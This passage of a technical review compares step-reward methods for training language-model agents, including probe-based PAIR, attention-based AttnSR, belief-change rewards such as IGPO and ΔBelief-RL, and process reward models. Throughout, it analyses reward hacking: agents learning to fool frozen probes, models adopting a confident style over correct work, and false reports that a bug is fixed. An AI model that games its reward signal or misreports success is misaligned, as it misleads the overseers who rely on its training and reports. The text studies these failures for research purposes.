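The probes' training data may have mattered more. Failed corrections made up 73% of the data for RLFR's correction probe. There were hundreds of thousands of them, so the probe had many chances to learn that a plausible correction can be wrong. Yeung and Ramaswamy note that their data had no matched examples of wrong arithmetic in the confident style. They suggest rewriting right and wrong solutions in the same neutral prose before fitting the probe, but they have not tried this.

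How easily the model can earn the reward honestly probably matters as well. To make a retraction, the model only has to identify the doubtful claim and withdraw it, which the untrained Gemma model could already do. Retractions improved first. By update 60, correct retractions had risen from 13% to 50% of the flagged false claims, while successful corrections had fallen from 4% to 3%. Corrections became more common only later, under a reward that favoured them and penalised too many retractions. In Countdown, the small model had no such easy honest option, and adopting a style was easier than finding the right equation. Wong and colleagues varied the difficulty of the training problems in their coding task and found that models cheated less often when the problems were easier. The verifier-trained Countdown model took longer to collapse, which fits this pattern, although the probe also suited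 that model's responses better.

RLFR also used weaker training, with a learning rate one tenth as large and a penalty 20 times heavier for moving away from a reference copy of the model. Prasad and colleagues acknowledge that their model might learn to mislead the probes if training continued.

Long agent tasks have a similar problem to Countdown. Writing a confident report that a difficult bug is fixed is easier than fixing it, and either could raise the forecast. The core version of the proposal, unlike the failed Countdown runs, keeps the outcome reward, but with purely local credit, training would still reinforce the step that contains a false report.

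## Agent training experiments with step rewards read from internal states

Several experiments in 2026 trained agents on step rewards computed from the agent's own activations or attention patterns. With equal numbers of training runs, most of these agents did better than agents trained on the outcome alone. PAIR, Kim and colleagues' method, is the most direct test of a probe as a step reward. It raised success rates by about six percentage points on two sets of tool-use tasks, a small lead given how much the results varied between training runs. Its probe estimates whether the current step is correct rather than whether the agent will eventually succeed.

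### How a probe can penalise a repair

After an agent makes an error, the error stays in the history that it reads before every later step. Kim and colleagues call this prefix contamination, the prefix being all the text before the current step. Suppose an agent has to work out the price of three adult tickets from a photo of a price list:

1. It runs a text-recognition tool, which returns "adult 12, child 8".
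2. It writes that an adult ticket costs 8, which is wrong.
3. It either multiplies 3 by 8, or looks at the tool's result again and multiplies 3 by 12.

Multiplying by 8 fits what the agent has just written, and multiplying by 12 contradicts it. A probe that measures how well a step fits the history might score multiplying by 8 at 0.9 and multiplying by 12 at 0.1. Training on these scores would teach the agent not to correct its errors.

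To find out whether probes behave this way, Kim and colleagues took stored runs of three to eight steps from two benchmarks. GTA has 229 tasks that require tools such as text recognition and search. ToolBench covers more than 16,000 web services, and they sampled 1,000 of its runs. For each run, the language model GPT-4o-mini rewrote one randomly chosen earlier step as a plausible error, such as a faulty inference, a misused tool, a misread result or reliance on outdated information. The last step stayed the same in both versions, so any difference in a probe's performance on it must come from the earlier steps.

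Kim and colleagues fitted linear probes to the activations of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on clean histories and tested them on both clean and contaminated ones. The probes' AUROC was much lower on the contaminated histories. Probes on attention patterns had a smaller drop but did worse on clean histories. Kim and colleagues attribute the drop to the model's original training, which rewards coherent continuations whether or not they are correct.

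The contaminated histories are somewhat artificial because the tool results after the rewritten step still come from the original, correct step. A real agent that called the wrong tool would see that tool's result, which might make the error easier to detect.

On the adversarial test cases mentioned earlier, all three hidden-state probes scored at chance or below, while the attention probe scored well above chance. However, the paper's main text and appendix describe these cases differently. In the main text, both the fluent errors and the repairs follow a contaminated history, but in the appendix only the repairs do, and the wrong steps follow a clean history. If the appendix is right, a probe could score below chance just by giving lower scores after any contaminated history, without preferring steps that agree with the error.

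On ToolBench, the accuracy of hidden-state probes fell from 0.85–0.90 when the error was in the previous step to 0.60–0.68 when it was seven or more steps back. Only the longest runs can contain an error that far back, so the difficulty of long runs may explain part of the drop.

Evidence also suggests that the activations contain the missing information. *Claim Laundering* (2026) fitted probes to detect whether an agent's last step had taken effect, including in cases where the record claimed success regardless of what had happened. Across all cases, the AUROC was between 0.77 and 1.00. A probe fitted on artificial examples and tested on real phone screens reached only 0.63, which suggests that the fitting data matter a great deal. In clean histories, a step that is consistent with the history is usually also correct, so a probe fitted only on those histories can score well without distinguishing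 the two.

### The two stages of PAIR

PAIR combines both kinds of internal signal. Its first stage is an ordinary logistic probe on h, the last-layer activations at the step's last token:

s_bc = σ(w₁·h + b₁)

The function σ turns any number into a probability. Kim and colleagues call the result a belief-consistency score, because they think it measures agreement with the history. The second stage is another logistic regression, which takes this score together with a list of attention features a:

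s_final = σ(w₂·[a, s_bc] + b₂)

The features describe each attention head, a part of a layer that selects which earlier tokens to draw on. They record the head's highest attention value, how widely its values vary, and the shares of its attention that go to the history and to the current step. Kim and colleagues fitted the second stage on clean and contaminated histories. They give conflicting accounts of whether they fitted the first stage on clean histories alone or on both.

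They expect the second stage to leave the first score unchanged when the history is clean and to correct it otherwise. The formula does not guarantee this, because the weight on s_bc is the same for every step. When the second stage detects contamination, it can only outweigh the first score with the attention features.

The combination helped on ToolBench, where PAIR's AUROC for judging single steps was 0.813, against 0.765 for the last-token probe. When Kim and colleagues left one type of error out of the second stage's training data, the AUROC on that type fell by at most 0.025. This is a fairly mild test, because GPT-4o-mini wrote the errors of every type, and a 7-billion-parameter agent may make quite different ones. PAIR's probabilities were also poorly calibrated on ToolBench, differing from the observed frequency of correct steps by an average of 22 percentage points.

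A larger difference between these tests and training is in the labels. Kim and colleagues describe labelling only the last step of a run, but during training PAIR scores every step, including the first, which may look very different from anything in the data PAIR was fitted on. They do not report how accurate PAIR is on early steps.

Unlike the core version of the proposal, PAIR scores step correctness instead of final success, and the reward that Kim and colleagues describe has no outcome term.

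### The momentum reward

Using s_final directly as the reward caused a problem for GRPO. Different runs of the same task received similar scores, which left little to compare within a group. Kim and colleagues therefore added a term that compares each step with the earlier steps in its run. They first soften the score and keep it between 0.05 and 0.95:

s̃_t = clip(σ(logit(s_final,t) / 2), 0.05, 0.95)

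The logit is the inverse of σ. A score of 0.9 becomes 0.75, and a score of 0.1 becomes 0.25. With m_t as the average softened score of all earlier steps, the reward is

r_t = σ(logit(s̃_t) + 5·(s̃_t − m_t))

The first step has nothing to compare with, so its reward is simply s̃_1. The table applies the formula to the ticket example, using the scores of a probe that prefers agreement with the history:

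| Step | Score | Softened score | Average of earlier steps | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: reads the list | 0.9 | 0.75 | none | 0.75 |
| 2: misreads the price | 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 3: multiplies by 8 | 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 3, alternative: goes back to 12 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.03 |

The momentum term reduces the reward for the repair from 0.25 to 0.03. It would have reduced the reward for the wrong multiplication in the same way if the probe had judged the steps correctly. The term magnifies the differences between steps, accurate or not, so its usefulness depends on how well PAIR corrects the first stage.

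Although this reward compares each step with earlier ones, it is still closer to rewarding a score's level than its change, because a run that stays at a softened score of 0.75 receives 0.75 at each step. *TACO* (2026) reports that a tool-using model exploited a similar level reward, computed from its answers, by writing the answer early, and that rewarding the before-and-after difference instead prevented this.

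Comparing each step with the average of earlier steps can also reward a poor start. If training adds up the rewards over a run, five steps at 0.75 earn 3.75. A run that starts at 0.25 and then has four steps at 0.75 earns about 3.86, because the low first step makes every later step count as an improvement. GRPO's normalisation could change the exact comparison.

### Results on GTA and ToolBench

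Kim and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO for 500 updates, each with four runs of one task and at most ten steps per run. The methods below differ only in the reward, so each had the same budget of 2,000 runs. The table gives success rates, with the standard deviation over three random seeds where Kim and colleagues report it:

| Reward | GTA | ToolBench |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 0.185 ± 0.055 | 0.388 ± 0.035 |
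| Hidden-state probe on the last token | 0.137 ± 0.060 | 0.384 ± 0.038 |
| Attention probe on all layers | 0.222 ± 0.046 | 0.361 ± 0.030 |
| GPT-4o-mini as judge of each step | 0.239 ± 0.042 | 0.420 ± 0.028 |
| PAIR without momentum | 0.230 | 0.415 |
| PAIR | 0.249 ± 0.042 | 0.450 ± 0.025 |

PAIR had the highest average on both benchmarks among 16 methods. The others included two that branch each run into several continuations and two, IGPO and TIPS, that compute rewards from output probabilities. The comparison did not include a trained process reward model. With three seeds, PAIR's lead over outcome-only training is about 1.6 standard errors on GTA and 2.5 on ToolBench (p-values of roughly 0.2 and 0.07). Its lead over the judge is well within the noise on GTA and about 1.4 standard errors on ToolBench. Because PAIR led on both benchmarks, a real improvement is more likely than not, but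 its size is very uncertain.

The test sets are small. Kim and colleagues list 46 test runs for GTA in one place and 53 scored tasks in another, and either way PAIR's lead over outcome-only training is about three tasks. ToolBench has 200 test tasks, and GPT-4o-mini scored the answers, giving half credit for partly correct ones. The ToolBench environment replays stored results instead of running the tools, so an agent gets an error if it makes a valid call that has no close match in the stored solution. This could penalise agents for finding another route, which seems a particular problem in a study of repairs.

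The results only partly fit the contamination theory. On GTA, as the theory predicts, training with the hidden-state probe did worse than outcome-only training and training with the attention probe did better, though the hidden-state probe's deficit is only about one standard error. On ToolBench, the hidden-state probe did about as well as outcome-only training, and the attention probe did worse than both, even though it was slightly better than the hidden-state probe at judging single steps (AUROC 0.777 against 0.765). This fits the weak link between accuracy and usefulness in Wong and colleagues' coding experiments.

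The momentum term added 1.9 points on GTA and 3.5 on ToolBench. Without it, PAIR scored slightly below the judge on both. The gain on GTA may not be reliable, because PAIR with momentum reached only 0.226 in a separate tuning experiment with the same main settings, below the 0.230 it reached without momentum in the main comparison.

Kim and colleagues also evaluated each training run every 50 updates and reported the best result. They describe only a training and a test split, so they appear to have picked the best checkpoint using the test tasks. This inflates the scores. If ten checkpoints all had a true success rate of 0.20 and independent results on 50 tasks, the best would score about 0.29 on average. The real effect is smaller because the checkpoints were tested on the same tasks and share much of their training. Picking the best checkpoint also favours methods whose results fluctuate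 more between checkpoints, even though every method was treated the same way.

The experiment therefore cannot support a claim about sample efficiency. Kim and colleagues give poor sample efficiency as a reason for PAIR, but they publish no learning curves, and different methods may reach their best checkpoints after different numbers of runs. The results show only that PAIR produced a somewhat better checkpoint within the same budget of 2,000 runs.

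The saving in computation is clearer. PAIR takes about 0.2 milliseconds to score a step, while the judge takes 500. For the 20,000 scores in a full training run, PAIR needs about four seconds and the judge 2.8 hours. The figure for PAIR probably leaves out the extra time needed to keep attention patterns, which the fastest attention software does not store. It also leaves out the work of constructing labelled examples, 1,600 of them for ToolBench, which Kim and colleagues built using GPT-4o-mini and reference solutions. The judge's 2.8 hours of API calls, many of which could run in parallel, would not rule it out in an experiment of this size, though Kim and colleagues call it effectively unusable at scale.

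### Allocating the outcome by attention

*ATTNSR* (2026) uses attention patterns differently. After a run ends, its method, AttnSR, divides an extra reward among the earlier steps according to how much the later steps attended to them. It needs no probe or labelled steps.

The software first measures G(j, k), the average attention that step j pays to the agent's text and the environment's reply at step k, in six of the model's layers. It then gives the last step a relevance of 1 and works backwards:

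a_k = 0.85 · (sum over later steps j of a_j · G(j, k))

Take a three-step run in which step 3 pays 0.2 of its attention to step 2 and 0.1 to step 1, and step 2 pays 0.3 to step 1. Step 2 has a relevance of 0.85 × 0.2 = 0.17. Step 1 has 0.85 × (0.1 + 0.17 × 0.3) = 0.13, of which about a third is indirect, through step 2. AttnSR then lowers the values of recent steps, which tend to attract attention simply because they are recent, and combines the layers into shares p_k that add up to 1. The step reward is

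s_k = 0.25 · C · (R − R̄) · p_k

where R is the outcome, R̄ is a running average of outcomes, and C is a confidence value between 0 and 1. Confidence is high when the last step pays substantial attention to earlier steps, the shares are concentrated on a few of them, and the layers agree. If C is 0.5 and R̄ is 0.6, a success adds 0.05 in total and a failure subtracts 0.075. The agent still receives the ordinary outcome reward.

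AttnSR gives every step in a run a reward with the same sign, so it cannot distinguish good steps from bad ones within that run. In the software repair example, where an agent finds the faulty function at step 27 but breaks something else at step 38, the discovery would receive a negative reward. That penalty might be among the largest in the run, because later steps would draw heavily on the discovery. AttnSR concentrates the outcome reward on influential steps, but it still takes many runs to learn which of those steps help. It is therefore further from a success forecast than PAIR, although it was tested on longer tasks.

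The experiments trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with PPO, which already includes a critic. On ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, PPO and AttnSR each had 1,776 updates, with eight runs per update. The final agents solved 250 of 274 test tasks (91.2%) with PPO and 266 (97.1%) with AttnSR (p = 0.002, paired test). On ScienceWorld, success rose from 28.6% to 30.9%, which is not significant after correction for three comparisons. On WebShop, success rose by 0.8 points, but the average score fell by one point.

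The p-value accounts only for variation from the choice of test tasks. Each method was trained only once, and another pair of runs could give a different result. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, the standard deviation between seeds was 2.5 to 6 points for most methods, though those experiments used other tasks and much less training.

Unlike PAIR's results, these come with scores at several points in training. One epoch is a single pass through the training tasks, with the same number of runs for each method:

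| Task and method | Epoch 1 | Epoch 2 | Epoch 3 | Epoch 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld success, PPO | 36.5 | 69.3 | 89.4 | 91.2 |
| ALFWorld success, linear rewards | 43.4 | 59.9 | 79.2 | 92.3 |
| ALFWorld success, AttnSR | 37.6 | 70.4 | 91.2 | 97.1 |
| ScienceWorld score, PPO | 22.9 | 31.5 | 34.6 | 44.5 |
| ScienceWorld score, AttnSR | 27.1 | 35.6 | 41.2 | 46.4 |

AttnSR reached PPO's final ALFWorld result one epoch earlier, with a quarter fewer runs, but it led by only one or two points for most of training. With a 3-billion-parameter model, the lead was larger, at 61.3% against PPO's 33.2% after two epochs and 87.2% against 79.6% after four. The training software for the two methods also differed in parts of the critic at this model size, so the rewards may not account for the whole gap. These results are modest evidence of better sample efficiency. *ATTNSR* reports neither training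 time nor memory use.

The row with linear rewards is an ablation that keeps the outcome-based budget but gives each step a share proportional to its position, so later steps get more. It gained 1.1 points over PPO by the end, compared with 5.8 for AttnSR. But the ablation also removes the confidence factor, which changes the total reward as well as its allocation. Shuffling AttnSR's own shares among the steps, as Ma and colleagues did with their value head's credits, would have been a cleaner test. A version of AttnSR for GRPO, in which attention reweights each run's advantage, solved 55 ALFWorld tasks with the smaller model, up from 34. This comparison is weak because about a third of the runs in both groups failed due to formatting errors.

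AttnSR's headline 29.9% reduction in environment interactions on ScienceWorld comes from comparing the final agents during testing, not from training. The average test run took 21.5 steps instead of 30.7. The published averages for successful and failed runs imply that about 92% of the saved steps came from failed runs, which were shorter and slightly less common. Giving up earlier is useful if each step costs money, but it is different from solving tasks efficiently. The AttnSR agent also took fewer steps on the 268 matched tasks that both agents solved, averaging 7.4 instead of 11.1. On WebShop, its average run was longer, at 8.0 steps instead of 5.9.

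### Progress estimates for robots

An experiment on robots comes closer to the core version in how it computes credit. Qing, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *PF-RL*, trained vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and produce robot movements. A small network reads the model's last-layer activations and maps the current image and an image of the completed task to two points. The distance between the points estimates how many movements remain, and the value V is the negative of that distance. Each movement, a short sequence of motor commands, gets the credit

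A = −1 + V(next) − V(now)

If the estimate falls from ten remaining movements to eight, the credit is −1 − 8 + 10 = +1. A movement that reduces the estimate by one, as expected, gets 0, and a movement that leaves it unchanged gets −1. Qing and colleagues add this credit to GRPO's outcome advantage. Their method is closer to the core version than PAIR is, because it reads a change in a forecast from activations and combines it with the outcome. However, it forecasts the remaining distance to the goal rather than the probability of success, and it requires an image of the successful result, for which a software agent usually has no equivalent.

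On LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, success averaged 99.1% with the progress credit and 97.1% with GRPO, over three seeds and with the same training budget. The learning curves also rise faster with the progress credit. On four harder two-armed tasks, success averaged 92% with the progress credit and 79% with GRPO. Some of the lead may come from a training stage before reinforcement learning, where Qing and colleagues also use the progress estimate to weight the demonstrations, whereas GRPO starts from ordinary imitation.

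Qing and colleagues also tested a version that predicts progress directly as one number, which is closer to an ordinary probe. It did worse than the distance-based version on all four groups of LIBERO tasks. In one recording with a real robot, the estimated value fell sharply when a block slipped from the gripper and rose again after the robot recovered. A useful step reward should behave this way when an agent repairs an error, but the recording is a selected example.

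Two other proposals from 2026 are less closely related. Schaffer, Elkhayat and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Robot Rewarding*, suggest rewarding a robot when the final scene, as encoded by its policy's frozen image encoder, is similar to successful demonstrations. They have not yet trained a robot this way, and the reward would come only at the end of an attempt. *Right Makes Might* (2026) rewards similarity between the hidden states of correct solutions, but for reasoning problems rather than agent tasks.

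### What happened to the signals during training

PAIR's probes stay frozen while training changes the model whose activations they read. Kim and colleagues found signs that this can disrupt training. At learning rates of 5 × 10⁻⁶ and above, PAIR's rewards reached the ends of their range within 100 updates, the differences between runs almost disappeared, and task success dropped sharply. They therefore chose a rate of 3 × 10⁻⁷, which they consider low enough that the agent "does not learn to fool the probe" within 500 updates.

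This resembles the collapse in Yeung and Ramaswamy's Countdown experiment, and it happened with multi-step agents and a reward designed to be robust. Kim and colleagues did not investigate whether the agent had changed its text or its activations. In preliminary experiments, they refitted the second stage on new runs, but this did not improve results on GTA.

The slower rate may only have delayed the problem. In nine tuning runs, the best checkpoint was never the last one, and in three runs it was the first, after 50 updates. A gradual decline would produce this pattern, but so could chance. If the ten checkpoints in each run were equally good, there would still be about a 39% chance that the last one was never the best in any of the nine runs.

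The other two trained systems have some protection. AttnSR ties the sign of its rewards to the true outcome and limits their total to 0.25 per run, so an agent cannot make a failure count as a success by changing its attention. The agent could still reduce the penalty for failing by spreading its attention more evenly, which lowers the confidence value. Qing and colleagues keep refitting their progress network as the robot's model changes, and block the network's updates from reaching that model.

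None of these experiments measured how accurate the signal was on the trained agent's steps, compared the rewards for single steps with actual changes in the chance of success, or used a held-out probe to check whether the information was still present in the activations. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) ran a probe check of this kind after training models with a probe-based penalty for reward hacking. A newly fitted probe scored 0.97 to 0.98 at every checkpoint, even where the original probe had become less reliable.

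## Agent training experiments with rewards from output probabilities

Researchers can also read a model's expectations from its output probabilities, without fitting a probe. They append the correct answer to an unfinished run, compute how likely the model is to write it, and reward steps that make it more likely. Much of the evidence on rewarding turn-by-turn changes in belief comes from such experiments. These agents usually did better than agents trained on outcomes alone, but the gain varied a lot between studies. Most of these methods need the correct answer to every training task, so their rewards use information that an activation-based forecast doesn't have.

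### ΔBelief-RL and 20 Questions

In the game of 20 Questions, one player thinks of a secret word and the other asks up to 20 yes-or-no questions to find it. Auzina, Strüber and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction*, trained agents to ask the questions, while another language model gave the answers. Their method, ΔBelief-RL, appends the words "Is the secret" to the game so far and computes b_t, the probability that the agent's model continues with the secret word. The change after each turn is

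ΔBelief_t = log b_t − log b_(t−1)

The turn earns 0.1 times any increase, and decreases count as zero. Suppose the word is "honeycrisp" and the agent's initial belief in it is 0.001:

| Question and answer | Belief before → after | ΔBelief | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it found in nature? Yes | 0.001 → 0.002 | +0.69 | 0.07 |
| Is it a fruit? Yes | 0.002 → 0.04 | +3.00 | 0.30 |
| Is it a vegetable? No | 0.04 → 0.04 | 0 | 0 |
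| Is it red? No (a mistake) | 0.04 → 0.01 | −1.39 | 0 |
| Is it an apple? Yes | 0.01 → 0.20 | +3.00 | 0.30 |

Every turn's reward also includes the result of the game, worth 2 for a win, with deductions for each turn used and for repeated or badly formatted questions. The software compares each turn's total with the totals for the same turn in 15 other games about the same word. The belief reward for a turn counts only the change in belief on that turn.

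The logarithm makes these rewards different from changes in a success forecast. A rise from 0.002 to 0.04 earns as much as a rise from 0.05 to 1, because both multiply the probability by 20. With simple differences, the rewards would be 0.038 and 0.95. Early questions that narrow the search can therefore earn substantial rewards under the logarithm, even while the answer's probability is still low.

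Clipping the decreases breaks the cancellation that potential-based shaping relies on, yet it worked best of the five treatments that Auzina and colleagues compared. They explain that without clipping, large negative changes dominated the outcome reward. The game probably helps too, because a truthful answer can never rule out the secret word, so an ideal player's belief in it never falls. Decreases then come mostly from the agent's misunderstandings or from wrong answers, as when the simulated user in one published test game denied that Ujjain is in India. In software repair, by contrast, a step can do damage, and a reward that ignores decreases would treat that step like one that had no effect.

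The experiments used Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, first fine-tuned on example games. The main baseline was StarPO, a form of GRPO that gives all turns of a game the same advantage. The table shows the share of games won on 433 new words:

| Training | 1.7B | 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Example games only | 10.0% | 13.3% |
| StarPO | 16.5% | 24.4% |
| ΔBelief-RL | 24.8% | 33.7% |

(Other tables in the paper give 35.7% for the larger model.) DeepSeek-V3.2, with about 670 billion parameters, won 14.4% of its games without training on the game.

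Some of the wins may come more from the game's rules than from better questions. In the published games, the ΔBelief-RL agent often names several candidates at once, which gives it several guesses per turn. One game counted as a win when the agent asked whether the word was a sweet apple, "like a Fuji apple or a Honeycrisp apple". Listing candidates may also raise the measured belief directly, because language models tend to repeat words already in the text. The outcome reward also encourages listing, so StarPO could have learned it too, but its published questions contain fewer lists.

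The agents also did better at other tasks that involve asking questions. With the larger model, ΔBelief-RL beat StarPO by 12.6 points at guessing a city, 28.5 at solving a murder mystery with five suspects and 11.1 at diagnosing customers' problems. It also did better at finding out users' preferences. Its lead at the original game grew to about 26 points when the agents could ask 50 questions instead of 20. These results suggest the agents learned something general about gathering information, though all the tasks reward it.

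Auzina and colleagues describe the training as more sample-efficient. In their curves, the number of questions per game and the share of repeated questions fall faster than with StarPO. Neither of these behavioural measures shows how many games each method needs to reach a given success rate.

The researchers also tested the signal without training. At each turn the agent wrote eight questions, and the software kept the one whose answer raised the belief most. All three models tested succeeded more often. This is more direct evidence than a correlation on stored runs, but it somewhat overstates the signal's value, because the software used the secret word to choose questions and so passed information about it to the agent.

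Training collapsed when the belief reward had a weight of 0.5 or more. The raw changes ranged from about −22 to +24, so at a weight of 0.5 a single turn could earn about 12, six times the reward for winning.

### Search agents with known answers: IGPO and TIPS

Two other methods apply the idea to agents that answer factual questions by searching. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Information Gain-based Policy Optimization*, introduced IGPO, which rewards each turn with the change in the average log-probability of the correct answer's tokens. They trained Qwen2.5 models with up to ten turns per run and 16 runs per question, using the same settings for every reward. The scores below measure word overlap with the correct answer, averaged over seven benchmarks:

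| Reward | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome only (GRPO) | 32.3 | 51.9 |
| Changes in belief only | 34.6 | 53.5 |
| Both | 48.9 | 60.2 |

IGPO's credit is less local than its turn rewards suggest. It adds up the rewards from each turn onward without discounting, so most of the intermediate beliefs cancel. Ignoring normalisation, each turn's credit is the outcome plus the belief at the end of the search, minus the belief before the turn. Potential-based shaping would remove that final belief, but IGPO keeps it, so a run that finds the right document but answers wrongly scores higher than one that finds nothing. This may explain the large gain for the 3-billion-parameter model, because its runs on a question more often all fail, leaving GRPO with no reward differences to learn from. *IG-Search* (2026) describes a similar method that also provides a training signal when all runs fail. It reports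 a lead of 0.9 points over the best competing step-level method, with 6.4% more training time.

IGPO's scores also rose faster than GRPO's per token used in updates. This comparison measures efficiency but leaves out the resources used by the searches.

Hu and colleagues found a much smaller gain when they ran IGPO as a comparison method. With Qwen3-4B, IGPO gave exactly correct answers to 36.9% of questions and GRPO to 37.1%. With Qwen3-8B, the figures were 40.1% and 38.8%. These experiments used newer models, four runs per question instead of 16, and at most five turns, any of which could explain the smaller gain.

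*TIPS* (Xie, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) bases rewards on the change in the log-probability of any accepted answer. A frozen copy of the agent, replaced every 200 updates, computes this probability. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with at most four searches per question, gave exact answers to 41.7% of questions after training with TIPS, 37.3% with PPO and 28.5% with GRPO. Most of this gap seems to come from differences in training stability, since PPO's results drifted late in training and GRPO's collapsed after about 320 of the planned 500 updates.

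In theory, TIPS should only reduce noise. Xie and colleagues set the final potential to zero and use full returns (λ = 1), so the added rewards amount to a baseline. PPO's critic also supplies a baseline, and an exact critic would cancel the added one. The improvement may come from helping an inexact critic, but other results don't fit the theory well. When they replaced the copy of the agent with Llama-3.1-8B, the score fell to 29.0%, well below PPO's. A poor potential should slow learning without changing the training objective, so either the added noise was severe or the implementation departed from the theorem.

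Keeping the same frozen copy throughout training lowered the scores, though they stayed above PPO's. A version that discarded decreases in belief scored 35.2%, against 40.9% for the ordinary version in the same comparison. Discarding decreases had the opposite effect in 20 Questions. The difference may arise because a search can return misleading documents, which would make a fall in belief useful information about the agent's query.

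A belief score can also guide exploration. When the correct answer's log-probability drops during a turn, *TREEHCA* (Mukherjee, Carleton and colleagues, 2026) returns to the point before that turn, tries several alternatives and continues one, favouring those that raise the score. The rewards come from the branches' final results, and the scores help determine how much each branch counts. With Qwen2.5-3B and five runs per question, this gave 44.9% exact answers, compared with 43.6% for IGPO. In a test with a single training seed, choosing turns by this score beat choosing them at random by 2.7 points, but beat choosing turns where the model was uncertain by only 0.6 points. The method took 9–11% more training time than a tree-search method based on uncertainty.

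### SIOP: agreement instead of a known answer

SIOP, the method of Hu and colleagues, needs no correct answers. The agent attempts each question four times, and a separate language model groups the final answers by meaning. Each group c receives a weight q(c), which depends on how many runs it contains and how well the retrieved documents support its answer. A turn in a run that ends in group c earns

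q(c) · [log p(c after the turn) − log p(c before it)]

where p(c) is the average probability of a few answers from the group. The run also earns a reward based on q(c) at the end. SIOP thus rewards turns for leading towards the answer that the run eventually gave, and rewards them more if other runs agreed.

The method can reinforce a mistake that most runs share. Suppose three runs give the same wrong answer and one gives the right answer, so the answers start with weights of 0.75 and 0.25. The software multiplies each weight by e^r, where r measures the support from the documents on a scale from 0 to 1, and then rescales the weights to add up to 1. Even if the documents fully support the right answer and give the wrong one no support, the products are 0.68 for the right answer and 0.75 for the wrong one. At the published settings, a three-to-one majority therefore always keeps the larger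 weight. Training then makes the majority's answer more common, and once all four runs agree, no run gives a different answer for the documents to support. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their correction may be unable to reverse large majorities.

In their experiments, this danger did not outweigh the benefits over 300 updates. SIOP gave exact answers to 36.0% of questions with Qwen3-4B and 38.8% with Qwen3-8B. The better of two methods that reward agreement only at the end of a run scored 35.3% and 37.7%. SIOP led by only about one point, and the tables don't show how much results vary between training runs. Giving every turn of a run the same total credit lowered Qwen3-4B's score to 35.1%, which is weak evidence that the turn-level credit helped.

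One published run shows that a turn's reward can be a poor measure of its usefulness. The agent had to find the birthday of Zeinab Jammeh's husband. Its first search identified the husband but received −1.45, apparently because the results began with an unrelated chemist. The search that found the date received +0.20, and writing down the answer received +2.79. SIOP adds later rewards to earlier turns, so the first search still had a positive total before normalisation. If each turn were credited only with its own reward, training would have discouraged that search.

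*InfoPO* also doesn't use the known answer. It rewards turns whose feedback changes what the agent is likely to do next. Its weakness differs from SIOP's, because feedback can change an agent's plans without improving them.

### Comparison with activation probes

The table compares these methods with a probe that forecasts final success:

| | Probability of the known answer | SIOP | Success probe |
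|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer during training | Needed for every task | Not needed | Not needed, but fitting the probe requires outcome labels |
| Extra computation | Scores the answer after every turn; from under 0.02% more time (IGPO) to 16–18% (TIPS) | Scores and groups answers; 23% more time | Almost none, or a second pass with a frozen reader |
| Tasks without a single answer | Poorly suited, unless developers can list the accepted answers | Possible if software can group answers by meaning | Suitable if something can judge success |
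| What the agent could inflate | The known answer's probability, for example by listing candidates | Agreement on any answer, and early commitment to it | Any text or activations that the probe associates with success |

A success probe is better suited to software repair than a reward based on output probabilities, because a correct patch may have a lower probability per word than a similar patch that fails the tests. The probe only has to predict whether the tests will pass, however the agent writes the patch.

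Several findings should carry over to such a probe. Step rewards based on changing beliefs can improve training when developers combine them with the outcome reward, and they work best when they are small relative to it. In both TIPS and ΔBelief-RL, larger weights removed most or all of the gain. The TIPS experiment that never replaced the copy also suggests that a permanently frozen reader may become less useful as the agent improves, even if its activations keep their meaning. Results on decreases in belief conflict, so developers should test clipping on each kind of task.

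The evidence on reward hacking applies much less well to success forecasts. Wang and colleagues conclude that IGPO's reward is not vulnerable to hacking, because training on changes in belief alone did not collapse. But that reward is calculated using the correct answer. If an agent relies on a false document, the probability of the correct answer should fall, whereas a success forecast may rise because the agent seems to have found what it needed. A probe can use only the information in the model's activations, so it may reproduce the model's mistakes. In this respect it resembles SIOP more than IGPO, although its outcome labels give it a connection to the truth that SIOP lacks.

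The runs were also much shorter than typical coding runs, with training limits ranging from four searches to 20 questions. PAIR scored higher than IGPO and TIPS on short tool-use tasks, but nobody has yet compared a probability-based reward with an activation-based forecast of final success on the same long tasks.

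## Comparison with learned process reward models

A process reward model scores an agent's steps, as a success probe does, but it is a separate model. Because it has its own weights and can receive other information, it can recognise mistakes that the agent has missed. It also takes more computation, although this matters less in long agent tasks, where collecting the runs takes most of the time. Nobody seems to have trained agents with each method under the same conditions, so the evidence on which works better is indirect.

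### Learning to score steps from finished runs

The first process reward models scored the steps of maths solutions. Lightman and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, trained theirs on human labels for each step. Doing the same for agents would be very expensive, because runs are long and the labeller has to know what state the software was in at every step. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (Oh, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out another difficulty, which is that agents take actions nobody can undo to retry the step, such as sending an email or deleting a file.

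Choudhury (2025), in *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents*, took the labels from ordinary runs instead. The method, AgentPRM, has three stages:

1. The agent attempts each task several times. Software finds the runs that took the same action in the same state and averages their final rewards, with a discount for the steps still to come.
2. A language model with 3 billion parameters learns to predict this average from the text of the history and the action.
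3. In stored states, the agent writes alternative actions. The reward model ranks them, and training makes the preferred one more likely.

The agent then collects new runs, and the cycle repeats. If an action occurs in only one run, its label is that run's discounted result. Researchers label data for a success probe in almost the same way. The main difference is that a process reward model is a whole fine-tuned model, while a probe is a linear formula applied to the agent's activations.

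On new ALFWorld tasks, the agent's success rate rose from 64.9% to 73.9%, 85.8% and finally 88.1% over three rounds. Choudhury compared these results with prompted models and with imitation of expert runs, but not with reinforcement learning on the outcome alone, so we can't tell how much the step scores contributed. The number of runs is also unclear, because the paper gives 10,000 per round in one place and 70,000 for the same success rates in another.

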